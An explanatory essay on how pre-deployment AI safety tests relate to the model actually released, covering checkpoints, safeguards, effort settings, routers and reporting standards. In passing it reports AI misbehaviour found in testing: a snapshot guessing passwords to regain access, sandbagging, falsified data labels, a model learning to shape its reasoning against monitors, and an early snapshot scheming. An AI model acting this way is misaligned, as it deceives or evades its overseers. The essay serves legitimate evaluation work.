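# Does pre-deployment testing cover the AI model that is actually released?

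## What a test before release is a test of

Pre-deployment testing examines what an AI model can do, and how it tends to behave, before its public release. For large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, testers check whether the model could help someone break into a computer system or make a weapon, how reliably it refuses harmful requests, and whether it misleads the people who rely on it. The results usually come out around the day of release. They apply strictly to the form of the model that was tested, though readers may naturally take them as results about the product. Because a model takes many forms before release, the one tested may be the same as the product, slightly different or very different.

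### From training run to product

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, describes development in stages. In pre-training, the developer trains a neural network on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and other material, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. This produces a base model, which is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly the network's nodes connect to one another. In post-training, the developer adjusts these weights further by training the model on narrower sets of examples, rewarding outputs it wants and penalising those it does not. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications, so a lot of testing happens while the weights are still changing.

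Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints or snapshots. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also mentions a "helpful-only" version, which testers use to measure what the model can do without safeguards. Late in training, one snapshot becomes the release candidate, the copy the developer intends to release. Anthropic evaluates several snapshots during training, then bases its final judgement of dangerous capabilities on the release candidate and the trend across earlier snapshots.

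The deployed configuration is the released weights plus the rest of the system that users interact with. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Developers write a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message). They may add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model memory, tools and a loop in which to act. They also add safeguards. Some of these, such as training the model to refuse, change the weights. Others are separate from the weights, including classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, monitoring, and limits on who gets access.

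Two products can differ only in that outer layer. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that it builds both products on one model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strict protections against misuse in biology and hacking, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. When Fable's classifiers block a request, another model answers the user instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

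Release usually happens in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) sets out three: research in sealed-off computing environments, internal deployment (in which employees use the model for practical work), and external deployment. OpenAI evaluates the model and the safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next.

### Who tests, and where the results appear

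The developer does most of the testing before a model's release. Anthropic ran the majority of the Opus 5 evaluations in-house. Companies that build models do much of the industry's testing themselves, according to *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Business Standard, November 2026).

Government institutes also test models before release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards agency NIST, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements in that title are with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI's 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI remain in force on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White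 House pivots toward safety* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and two outside evaluators, METR and Frontier Design, tested the underlying model before the release of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security reports. The distinction between the underlying model and the released products matters because the two products add different safeguards to it.

In late 2024, for example, the US and UK institutes tested o1, then OpenAI's newest model, during a limited period before its release. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists three methods. The testers asked the model questions and graded its answers, gave it tasks in a virtual environment with software tools, and had scientific experts watch it work. On 40 public cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45%, while the best model the US institute compared it with solved 35%.

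When it releases a model, the developer publishes its own results, and often some of the outsiders', in a report called a system card. The card for Opus 5 runs to more than 190 pages and covers weapons, hacking, refusals, the model's safety as an agent, and ordinary skill at coding or mathematics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has chapters on health advice, hallucinations, obedience to restrictions, and jailbreaks, which are inputs written to get round safeguards. The company that writes a system card also sells the model, which is one reason to check which version the tests used. Anthropic states near the front of the Opus 5 card that, "unless specified otherwise", the results come from the final snapshot with safeguards on. This is a good default, but readers have to find the exceptions themselves.

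### Behaviour as a function of three things

A compact notation helps here. It comes from Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, a position paper by four computer scientists at Oxford. They write

B = f(M, S, C)

where B is the behaviour of the system in use, M the model weights, S the scaffolding (prompt, memory, retrieval of documents, user interface, tools) and C the deployment context, meaning who uses the system, for what tasks, and under what oversight. Their list for S does not mention safety classifiers, but anything that screens a model's inputs and outputs from outside the weights fits most naturally there. Refusal training belongs to M.

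Their worked example is a hospital tool that helps clinicians decide on treatment, with the same model deployed in two ways. The plain deployment passes the user's question straight to the model and returns the first reply. The other adds a clarification step, which requires the model to ask for the patient's history, current medications and known allergies before it recommends anything. When a user asks about a drug interaction, the model in the plain deployment answers the question as asked, while the model with the clarification step points out what it hasn't been told about the patient and declines to give a recommendation until it has that information.

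Suppose someone asks whether ibuprofen and paracetamol are safe together, but doesn't mention that the patient also takes a blood thinner. It would be correct to answer that the two are generally fine to combine, but this would be poor advice for this patient, because taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner raises the risk of bleeding.

The two deployments give B₁ = f(M, S₁, C) and B₂ = f(M, S₂, C). M is the same in both, and C is too by stipulation. Any test T whose result depends only on M therefore returns the same T(M) for both deployments, although only one outputs a question about the blood thinner. No such test can distinguish them, however long or careful it is. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data are equally compatible with two different states of the world. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that a test of the model settles how the system behaves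 only if S and C are held fixed or make no difference, and they think neither condition usually holds in real deployments.

Nobody can run M by itself. Even typing a single question into an otherwise empty window involves a choice of S and C. In practice, then, every test measures f(M, S, C) at a particular setting, and the issue is how far that setting is from the one users get.

The logic of the argument is hard to fault, but it doesn't show how much S and C change behaviour. If they changed it very little, a test at one setting would be enough for the others. The available measurements suggest that they can change it considerably. When the US institute tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, the model alone scored well below human experts on most sets of biology questions, but with access to bioinformatics tools it did better, sometimes better than the experts, according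 to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Anthropic found that Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the programming interface with no system prompt. In a separate stress test, Vishwarupe and colleagues found that the effect does not necessarily carry over from one model to another.

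They also respond to objections, two of which are serious. The first is that only tests of the model itself can scale, because every hospital's set-up is different and developers couldn't be compared without a common standard. They agree that comparison is needed but reply that the pursuit of it has made the tests less valid, and they propose testing every model with the same few standard scaffolds. The second objection is that companies already monitor their deployed systems through usage data and live experiments. They accept this but answer that clicks and completed tasks show whether a system serves the deployer's goals, and that a user who accepts a wrong answer without checking it may be counted as a success. This reply is fair, but it shows only that the usual metrics were built for another purpose, not that usage data could never be used to answer safety questions.

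### Four premises

With the notation in hand, it is easier to see what somebody assumes who moves from "it passed" to "it is safe as released". A pass means that behaviour was acceptable for the tested weights, at the tested setting, on the tested inputs. The conclusion concerns other weights perhaps, another setting perhaps, and inputs that nobody has seen yet. Four premises bridge the distance:

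1. The weights that the testers examined are the weights on release, or differ from them harmlessly.
2. The configuration around the weights is the same: system prompt, safeguards, tools, routing between models.
3. The test inputs represent real use, including the sectors and people the product will reach.
4. Nothing relevant changes afterwards.

Even when the test was run on exactly the right object, all four assume that it measured what it was meant to measure and that its pass mark was sensible.

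Testers are often careful to limit their claims to the weights they tested. In their summary of the o1 exercise, reported by NIST, the two institutes state that it "makes no claims about the performance of other versions of o1". Configuration and inputs affect a test's external validity, meaning whether its results hold outside test conditions. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten members including the United States, the European Union and Japan, advises evaluators to match the conditions of use as far as is practical. For example, a test for a customer-service product should approximate the prompts, style of interaction and difficulty that the product will meet. Tests may not achieve this, and the *International AI Safety Report* describes an evaluation gap between test results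 and real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats later updates as an ordinary stage of development. Developers keep fine-tuning released systems, which alters M, and connect them to new sources of facts, which alters S.

If a premise fails, the product may still be safe, but the test no longer supports that claim and other evidence is needed. Moderate doubts also add up, so someone who is 90% sure of each of the four premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% sure that all four hold (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). The premises are probably not independent, though, because a rushed release could make several fail at once.

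### What a model can do, and what it tends to do

How much a mismatch between the tested and released models matters depends on what the test is meant to measure. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. In a capability test, testers push a model to find the most it can do. A behaviour test estimates what a model does, and how often, under given conditions.

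*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has the capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". By this definition, a refusal is not evidence that the system lacks the capability. Capability alone also doesn't determine behaviour. In experiments for *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, because they differed in traits such as aversion to risk.

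The Opus 5 card contains an example of both kinds of test. Anthropic tested whether the model could run a harmful influence campaign on its own. The helpful-only version fell well short of what an autonomous operation would need, and the fully trained model, with its safeguards, refused the tasks.

If Anthropic had tested only the version it sells, the model would have refused and scored close to zero. That score would not have shown whether the model was unable to run a campaign or was only refusing to, and a jailbreak can get past refusals. A low score from the helpful-only model, which does not refuse, is better evidence of inability. The version on sale has the same underlying skill, and refusing can only lower its score, so it should do no better given the same tools. The helpful-only model is therefore suitable for this test even though it will never be sold.

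The helpful-only version is useless, however, for measuring how often Opus 5 agrees to help with such a campaign, because its developers removed the model's tendency to refuse and customers will not use that version. This test needs the final weights, the actual safeguards and system prompt, and requests like those that people send.

In terms of f, a capability test searches for a maximum over the settings that a determined user could put together, while a behaviour test estimates an average at the setting on sale. The premise about configuration therefore requires a behaviour test to use the setting on sale, but a capability test can use any setting at least as strong as the strongest one users could assemble.

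The requirement that the tested model be at least as strong as the released one is hard to meet, and testing a weaker copy underestimates the risk. The copy of o1 that the institutes received had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. They adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for it to recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests, according to NIST. Their scores were therefore a lower bound on what o1 could do. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, states that a capability claim which omits how the testers got the model to perform "is really just a claim about a testing configuration". The need to test a model at full strength is also why developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, even though customers won't see those versions.

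Safeguard tests combine features of both kinds. Testers try as hard as they can to get past the safeguards, as in a capability test, but the safeguards have to be the ones that will be released. In the 2024 exercise on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, publicly available jailbreaks got past the built-in safeguards in most cases, and UK AISI could routinely get past them with a mix of public and private jailbreaks. NIST describes both findings as applying to the version of the safeguards that each institute tested. If a developer adds a classifier a week later, the findings no longer directly apply to its system.

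## Testing an earlier checkpoint instead of the final model

Before releasing o1 on 5 December 2024, OpenAI tested two versions of it, a near-final checkpoint and the version it released. OpenAI (2024) states in the model's system card which tests used which version. It ran its own checks on refusals, jailbreaks, hallucination and bias on the released version. External red teamers, outside experts who try to get harmful answers out of a model, tested the near-final checkpoint. OpenAI also used that checkpoint for the evaluations under its Preparedness Framework, its policy on catastrophic risks. Those evaluations determined whether OpenAI could release o1, because its rule was to release only models that scored "medium" or below with their safeguards in place.

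OpenAI did some more post-training on the same base model between the earlier checkpoint and the final model. It describes the gains as incremental, such as better instruction following and formatting, and concludes that the earlier frontier tests still applied to the final model.

The division of work is partly sound. Most of the behaviour tests rightly used the release. The capability tests used an earlier copy, and there is reason to doubt that it was as strong as the release. Trouble with tool calls and output format may have lowered the scores of the copy that the US and UK institutes tested. OpenAI identifies that copy only as "a version of the o1 model", but if it resembled the near-final checkpoint, the later training targeted that weakness. Red teaming an earlier copy is harder to defend, because red teaming probes refusals, which a little post-training can change.

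One result in the card comes from an even earlier model, o1-preview, which OpenAI had released in September. OpenAI says in its scope statement that the tests of o1's chain of thought (the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers) cover the December release. But by its own description, OpenAI estimated how often the model deceives users by running an automated monitor over roughly 100,000 answers from o1-preview. It reports the result, 0.17%, as a rate for o1.

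The next card covers o3-mini, released on 31 January 2025. OpenAI (2025) reports that the red teaming and two persuasion tests with human participants used a near-final checkpoint, while everything else used the final model. Red teamers compared answers from the near-final o3-mini, o1 and GPT-4o without knowing which was which, and rated o3-mini about as safe as o1. The security firm Gray Swan also opened the near-final checkpoint to jailbreakers on 4 January, 27 days before release. Their attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time on average, compared with 1.9% for o1. OpenAI judged that the risk recommendations based on these tests remained valid for the final model. That may be right, but the 3.6% rate was measured on a checkpoint that OpenAI did not release.

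### "Nearly identical"

The practice drew wider attention in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported on testing at OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved said that testers had only days to evaluate o3, whereas GPT-4 was tested for six months. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company then keeps developing. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had run its most demanding misuse tests only on older and less capable models. These tests involve fine-tuning a model on specialised data to see what it can then do.

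The drop in testing time from six months for GPT-4 to days for o3 is probably less steep than it looks, though some o3 testers may well have had only days. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects public statements on how long outside evaluators had access to each model. miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked the results. By that account, OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini mentions 15 days of outside work, and the evaluator METR put its own at three weeks. For GPT-4, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts about seven months before launch, but didn't state how long any of them had access.

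OpenAI's reply would settle the matter if "nearly identical" meant nearly identical in behaviour. Two late checkpoints from one training run share a base model and almost all of their training, but a small amount of further training can completely change a test result if it targets the behaviour being tested. For example, a helpful-only model and the released version can share a base model yet respond to a harmful request in opposite ways. It therefore matters which training came after the test and whether anyone measured its effect.

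### What Anthropic and OpenAI do now

Anthropic's default for Claude Opus 5 was to test the final snapshot with safeguards on, which is clearer than the arrangement for o1. The exceptions are in the part of the system card on catastrophic risk.

For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic ran its automated tests on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, and reports the highest score on each test. This is cautious because the best of several noisy scores tends to be slightly above the true level. On one of two long virology tasks, for example, Opus 5 scored 0.802, just above the 0.80 threshold for notable capability, and luck in one snapshot could explain the difference. However, the reported scores may not describe any single model. The best results on virology and image questions may come from different versions, neither of which was released.

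A second, more important exception concerns Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Opus 5 did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on the automated tests, and sometimes slightly better. To show that Mythos 5 was nonetheless stronger, Anthropic used an experiment in which a model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a protein-design campaign by itself. The goal was to produce 30 designs that bind one protein but not a nearly identical related one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. An early snapshot of Opus 5 made two attempts, at different effort settings. One ended with 17 unranked designs, after the model had stopped trying to distinguish the two proteins. The other produced no designs, and the model gave no output for the last eight hours. Both times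 it got stuck checking its own work.

An early snapshot's failure is weaker evidence about the final model than a success would be. If the snapshot can do something, the final model probably can too, but the final model may also succeed where the snapshot failed. Getting stuck in self-checks looks like a habit that further training might remove. Anthropic describes it as a general limitation of Opus 5, which gives the argument some support, but concedes that it has not run these experiments at scale. The conclusion would be firmer if the released model had failed in the same way.

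Anthropic also ran its tests of AI research skill on an earlier snapshot, which it assesses "to be representative of the final model". The mismatch matters little here because Anthropic no longer relies on those tests. Opus 5 beats the top human thresholds on all but two of them, so they can't rule out advanced research skill. Anthropic bases its decision mainly on the experience of its own staff, who used the model extensively in their daily work before release and did not find it close to replacing senior researchers.

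Examining early snapshots can reveal warning signs that a developer would miss by examining only the finished model. During internal use, for example, an intermediate snapshot of Opus 5 was accidentally logged out of a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. Comparing snapshots can also help expose sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. If a score drops sharply late in training, the model may have lost the skill, learned to refuse, or started to hide what it can do. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests from two partly trained snapshots, as well as the final one and a helpful-only one. thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, which quotes the model's card, reports that another model graded the transcripts for signs of sandbagging and researchers reviewed those it flagged. They found no explicit case,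 then manually examined tests where scores had fallen a lot between checkpoints.

OpenAI did something similar with its 2026 flagship, Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes two tests of whether the model obeys restrictions. OpenAI built these tests only after Astra's training was complete, so their results presumably describe a finished model. Outside testers used other versions. Gray Swan used a "safeguards-enabled checkpoint" to measure prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document hijack an agent. Within 15 attempts per scenario, its attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, had a "near-final, representative version" for three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while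 GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100.

Both developers use the word "representative" without explaining alongside it what they compared. Apollo did not consider the low rates it found to be substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way, because the testing window was short and the model often recognised that it was being tested.

### Cases where the checkpoint changed the result

UK AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, on a practice computer network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The earlier checkpoint finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, and the newer one finished it in 6 of 10. With so few runs, a gap at least this wide would turn up in about 37% of such comparisons even if the checkpoints were equally skilled (by Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples). The results suggest that later training made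 the model a better attacker, but they don't establish it.

There is stronger reason to think that training changed how well Astra can control its own chain of thought. OpenAI monitors this written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and a model that can shape it is harder to catch. OpenAI found that this ability grew during Astra's reinforcement learning (training by reward) to a degree it had not seen in earlier models. Testing an early checkpoint would therefore have made the monitoring seem more dependable than it turned out to be.

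An early snapshot can also look worse than the released model. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 includes Apollo Research's assessment of an early snapshot. Apollo advised against deploying that snapshot internally or externally because it found high rates of scheming and deception in situations where deception was useful to the model. Anthropic agreed that the snapshot was unreliable. It attributed much of the result to the snapshot's excessive readiness to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, and reported that later training had largely corrected this. If Apollo's advice is quoted without the model version, readers could mistake it for a verdict on the released model. However, Apollo's independent assessment covered only the early snapshot, and the assurance about later ones came from Anthropic itself.

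OpenAI's o3 scored lower on a capability test after release than it had as a preview. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested the preview on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that were easy for people but very hard for AI models at the time. The preview scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it could use far more computing power. When OpenAI released o3 the following April, the foundation tested it again and measured about 41% at the low effort setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI told the foundation that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and product use, and that it ran with less computing power. Because both the weights and the settings had changed, the published scores don't show how much each contributed to the drop. Still, people who judged the released model by the December scores expected too much of it.

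### Testing the release, or leaving a margin

The most direct solution is to freeze the weights, test them, and release exactly those. But every day of testing after the freeze delays the launch. If the tests reveal a fault and the developer trains the model further to correct it, the new version is untested, and the process can repeat. The developer would probably rerun only the tests that the correction could plausibly affect and reuse the other results, which again requires judging what the extra training did.

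The other defensible approach is to test early and leave room for growth. Suppose that a score of T on some test marks the point where a capability becomes dangerous. The checkpoint scores s, measurement error could hide up to e, and training before the next test could add up to g. The developer can rule the capability out if

s + g + e < T

In a hypothetical example, a developer sets a danger threshold of 60 on a hacking test, and an early checkpoint of its model scores 40. The developer adds 5 points for measurement error and, based on its past models, 10 points for the next round of post-training. The total of 55 is below the threshold, so the developer goes ahead with the training. The model gains 8 points, within the 10 allowed, and would now score 48. The developer releases it without testing it again.

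A few months later, the developer post-trains the same model again, this time to improve its use of tools, and relies on the same test result. This round adds 13 points, which brings the model to 61, above the threshold, but the only recorded score is still 40.

A retest between the rounds would have revealed this. Starting from 48, the same allowances give 48 + 10 + 5 = 63, which is over 60 before the second round begins. The developer would have had to test the model after that round or add stronger safeguards first. The original allowance was for one round, and the developer had already used most of it.

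This approach depends on g, which is a forecast, and in the example the second round gained more than any round was expected to. The allowance also has to cover what other people do with the model. OpenAI's o3-mini card describes all its capability results as a lower bound, because additional prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding could bring out more than the testers saw. The approach stops working when s is already above T, as with the research tasks that Opus 5 mostly passes, because there is no room left for a margin.

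This approach also suits only capability tests. Capabilities usually grow with training, so a developer can allow for the final model being more capable than the checkpoint. Behaviour can get better or worse. A model that refuses 98% of harmful requests at the near-final checkpoint may refuse 99% or 90% after the next round of training, depending on what that round contained, and Opus 4 shows how much one flaw in training can matter. Developers need to repeat tests of behaviour and safeguards on the version they release.

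### When developers test again

A developer that relies on a margin needs a rule for when that margin runs out, and the early rules were numerical. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 called for a full new assessment when a model had four times the effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, set a goal of testing for every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

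Compute thresholds like these are easy to check, but they measure the resources used to train a model rather than its capabilities. A short round of training on tool use can make a model more capable while adding very little compute. The time limits were meant to catch that kind of progress, but a model can change a lot in six months.

Later rules rely more on judgement. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally. It also covers any update with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that existing safeguards don't address, including small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. Google DeepMind's 2025 versions set an "alert threshold" below each critical capability level, meant to give warning before the model could reach that level between two rounds of testing. The gap between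 the two serves as the margin described in the example. The company says it may test more often, or move the threshold, if progress is fast enough to use up that margin.

A rule that requires a developer to retest a model after an unexpectedly large gain is somewhat circular, because the developer has to measure the model to notice the gain. The rule works only if the developer runs quick tests on every update and saves the more intensive ones for updates that stand out.

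Anthropic now does something like this. It evaluates each new model but may skip costly work, such as trials with human participants, if the model does not advance the frontier. It skipped expert red teaming and human trials on biological risk for Opus 5 because it judged that the model did not go beyond Mythos 5. That judgement rested partly on the protein-design experiment, which used an early snapshot, so results from an earlier version helped decide how much testing the final model got.

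### Why outside testers get early copies

Outside evaluators have less control than developers over which version they test, because the developer decides when they get access. If the final weights are fixed too late for an evaluator to test them and write up the results before the release decision, the evaluator has to start on an earlier version. For example, if the developer fixes the weights 5 days before release and the evaluator needs 15 days to test and 3 to write, testing must begin 13 days before the final model exists.

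The table below lists some of the disclosed cases. Those up to GPT-5.5 come from miclchen, and the last is from OpenAI's card for Astra.

| Model | Outside evaluator | What the evaluator received | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | An earlier checkpoint | 7 days |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | A first checkpoint four weeks before release | 3 weeks of evaluation |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | UK AISI | An early snapshot | Access from 7 days before launch |
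| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | One checkpoint, then another two days later | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | Two pre-release checkpoints | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Apollo Research | A near-final version | 3 days |

These cases may not be typical, since they are only the ones with a published duration. The compilation also doesn't say when developers fixed the weights, so the arithmetic above explains the pattern but doesn't prove it.

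METR's testing window for GPT-5 was one of the longest on record for a recent model because METR started on a checkpoint from four weeks before launch. Giving outside testers more time can therefore mean giving them an older copy, unless the developer also finishes the model sooner. Likewise, a minimum testing period set by law or a code of practice improves coverage of the released model only if the period starts when the weights are final.

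When a new checkpoint arrives partway through testing, evaluators may have to redo some of their work, because they write their prompts and tools to suit the checkpoint they have. Apollo received two checkpoints of Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and declined to give any formal assessment.

A workable compromise would be to do the long, exploratory testing on an early checkpoint and then repeat a small, fixed set of tests on the released model. If the two score similarly on that set, the earlier findings probably carry over, and the evaluator would know from any differences which findings to doubt. This comparison would also help define what it means for a checkpoint to be "representative" of the release.

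### Reporting which version was tested

Outsiders cannot check any of this unless the published results identify which copy of the model was tested. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, ISED, advises evaluators to specify the model or system configuration they tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turns that advice into requirements that a reader can score. STREAM is a reporting standard with 28 criteria, developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues think many of the criteria would suit other fields. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares reports on recent releases with the standard.

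Criterion 3(i) deals with model versions and has four items. Items A and B are the minimum, and C and D are for full credit:

- **A.** State which of the tested copies was identical to the deployed model, or make clear that none was.
- **B.** If the test included any other copies, state which had the full set of safeguards and which had a reduced set.
- **C.** If the test did not include the deployed model, estimate how far its capability differs from that of a tested copy.
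- **D.** Label the copies in each evaluation clearly and consistently.

For item C, McCaslin and colleagues accept any reasonable method, since no established one exists. A developer could run both versions of the model on a benchmark where neither scores near the maximum, or describe how their training differed and the likely effects. A short description in words is enough.

The biological tests in the Opus 5 card narrowly satisfy item A. Anthropic's default and its reliance on the release candidate for final decisions imply that the final model was among those tested, but the biology section mentions only "multiple model snapshots" and a helpful-only version.

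Item B is a partial pass. The helpful-only version clearly had its safeguards removed. The other snapshots have safeguards on by default, but Anthropic writes in the section on hacking that "production safety interventions" are off during evaluation there "as elsewhere in this card". The two statements are compatible if "safeguards" means the refusals trained into the weights and "production safety interventions" means the classifiers around the model, but readers have to infer this themselves.

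Item C does not apply to the automated tests if the final snapshot was among those tested. The protein-design experiment used only an early snapshot, so item C would apply to it if STREAM covered experiments of that kind. Anthropic describes what that snapshot did but does not estimate how the final model would differ. The reporting on the research-skill tests, which are also outside STREAM's present scope, is slightly better, because calling a snapshot "representative" amounts to estimating that the difference is small. McCaslin and colleagues would accept an estimate in words, but they suggest explaining the basis for it.

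Anthropic does not meet item D because it reports the highest score across snapshots under the single name Claude Opus 5, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the 0.802 in virology came from the released model. The example answer in STREAM, which describes an invented system called Apex 2.7, gives each tested snapshot its own name, date and time, and identifies the one that was later released to the public.

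## Variants and compressed builds sold under one name

A developer can test its final weights thoroughly and still leave part of its product line untested, because one name often covers several products. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 as a family of three models: Sol, the flagship; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. GPT-5.6 also has settings for how much work goes into an answer. OpenAI says that at the "ultra" setting, four agents work on a task in parallel by default.

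In August 2026, OpenAI put new versions of Sol and Luna into ChatGPT but kept the July versions in Codex, its coding product, so two versions of Sol were in use at the same time under the same name. OpenAI's system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), distinguishes the versions by month.

Which test results carry over from one product to another depends on whether the weights changed, the computation behind each answer changed, or both.

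| Product | Weights | Computation per answer | What could carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sibling ("mini", Luna) | Different | Usually less | The larger model's capability scores, as a rough ceiling |
| Higher effort setting | Same | More | Capability scores, as a minimum; behaviour results, as a first estimate |
| "Pro" version that runs several attempts | Same | Much more | The same as for higher effort |
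| Router that picks a model for each message | Those of whichever model answers | Varies | Each model's results, weighted by its share of messages |
| Quantized build | A rounded copy | Similar number of steps, each cheaper | Capability scores, if the rounding is mild |

### Sizes, effort settings and routers

Sol, Terra and Luna differ in their weights, so each needs its own tests. Sol, the largest, scored highest on HealthBench Professional, which grades answers to clinicians' questions, with 60.5 to Terra's 57.7 and Luna's 55.7. But Terra scored highest in a test of resistance to prompt injection through search results and function calls, with 0.946 to Sol's 0.910 and Luna's 0.897. OpenAI ran both tests on all three models, but it ran a more realistic test, which involves using the new model to replay past ChatGPT conversations, only on Sol.

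An effort setting changes how long a model reasons before it answers. For the August versions, OpenAI ran its safety tests at the lowest effort, to reflect the vast majority of use, and its capability tests at the highest. These settings suit the two kinds of test, but the safety results don't directly cover use at higher effort.

Different settings also make scores hard to compare. On HealthBench Professional, the August Sol scored 54.0 and the August Luna 44.1, both well below their July scores. The August runs probably used the lowest effort, so the drop could come from shorter reasoning, different weights or both. A reader looking up "GPT-5.6 Luna" could find either 55.7 or 44.1. OpenAI's July card is more informative because it shows how performance changes across effort levels instead of giving one score.

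A router adds another complication. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used one to choose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model for each message. If model *i* answers a share pᵢ of the messages and misbehaves at a rate rᵢ on those messages, the rate for the whole product is

r = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + …

Suppose the main model breaks a rule in 0.1% of its answers, a mini model does so in 1%, and the router sends the mini model a fifth of the messages. The product's rate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 1% = 0.28%, nearly three times the main model's rate. The developer also has to measure each model's rate on the kind of message the router sends it. If the mini model gets mostly simple questions, a test on difficult ones will overstate how often it breaks the rule in use. Capability tests, however, only need to cover the strongest model that users can reach.

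### GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026. Pro is slower and much more expensive. At launch, it was available to developers through the API and to customers on the Pro and Enterprise plans, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up*.

The system card published that day was for Thinking. In a post on the forum LessWrong titled *the current sota model was released without safety evals* ("sota" means state of the art), Parv Mahajan and a co-author argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research. They could find no public safety tests of it.

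They found the problem during another project, when they spent $6,000 running LAB-Bench, a set of biology research questions, on GPT-5.2 Pro by mistake instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. They noticed that Pro did considerably better. On questions about scientific figures, Pro scored 78.3% without tools, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 with tools. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 Pro, also without its own system card, eight weeks before Opus 4.6 came out.

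Readers of the post pointed out that Pro was probably the Thinking model with added software that runs several attempts and picks the best, and the two authors added a correction. The practice was also older than they had realised. OpenAI had referred users of o3-pro to the card for o3 because the two shared an underlying model. In its GPT-5 card, OpenAI called the ordinary model's safety results "strong proxies" for Pro's, but it did run biological tests on GPT-5 Pro, because the ordinary model was already near a danger threshold and parallel attempts could raise its scores.

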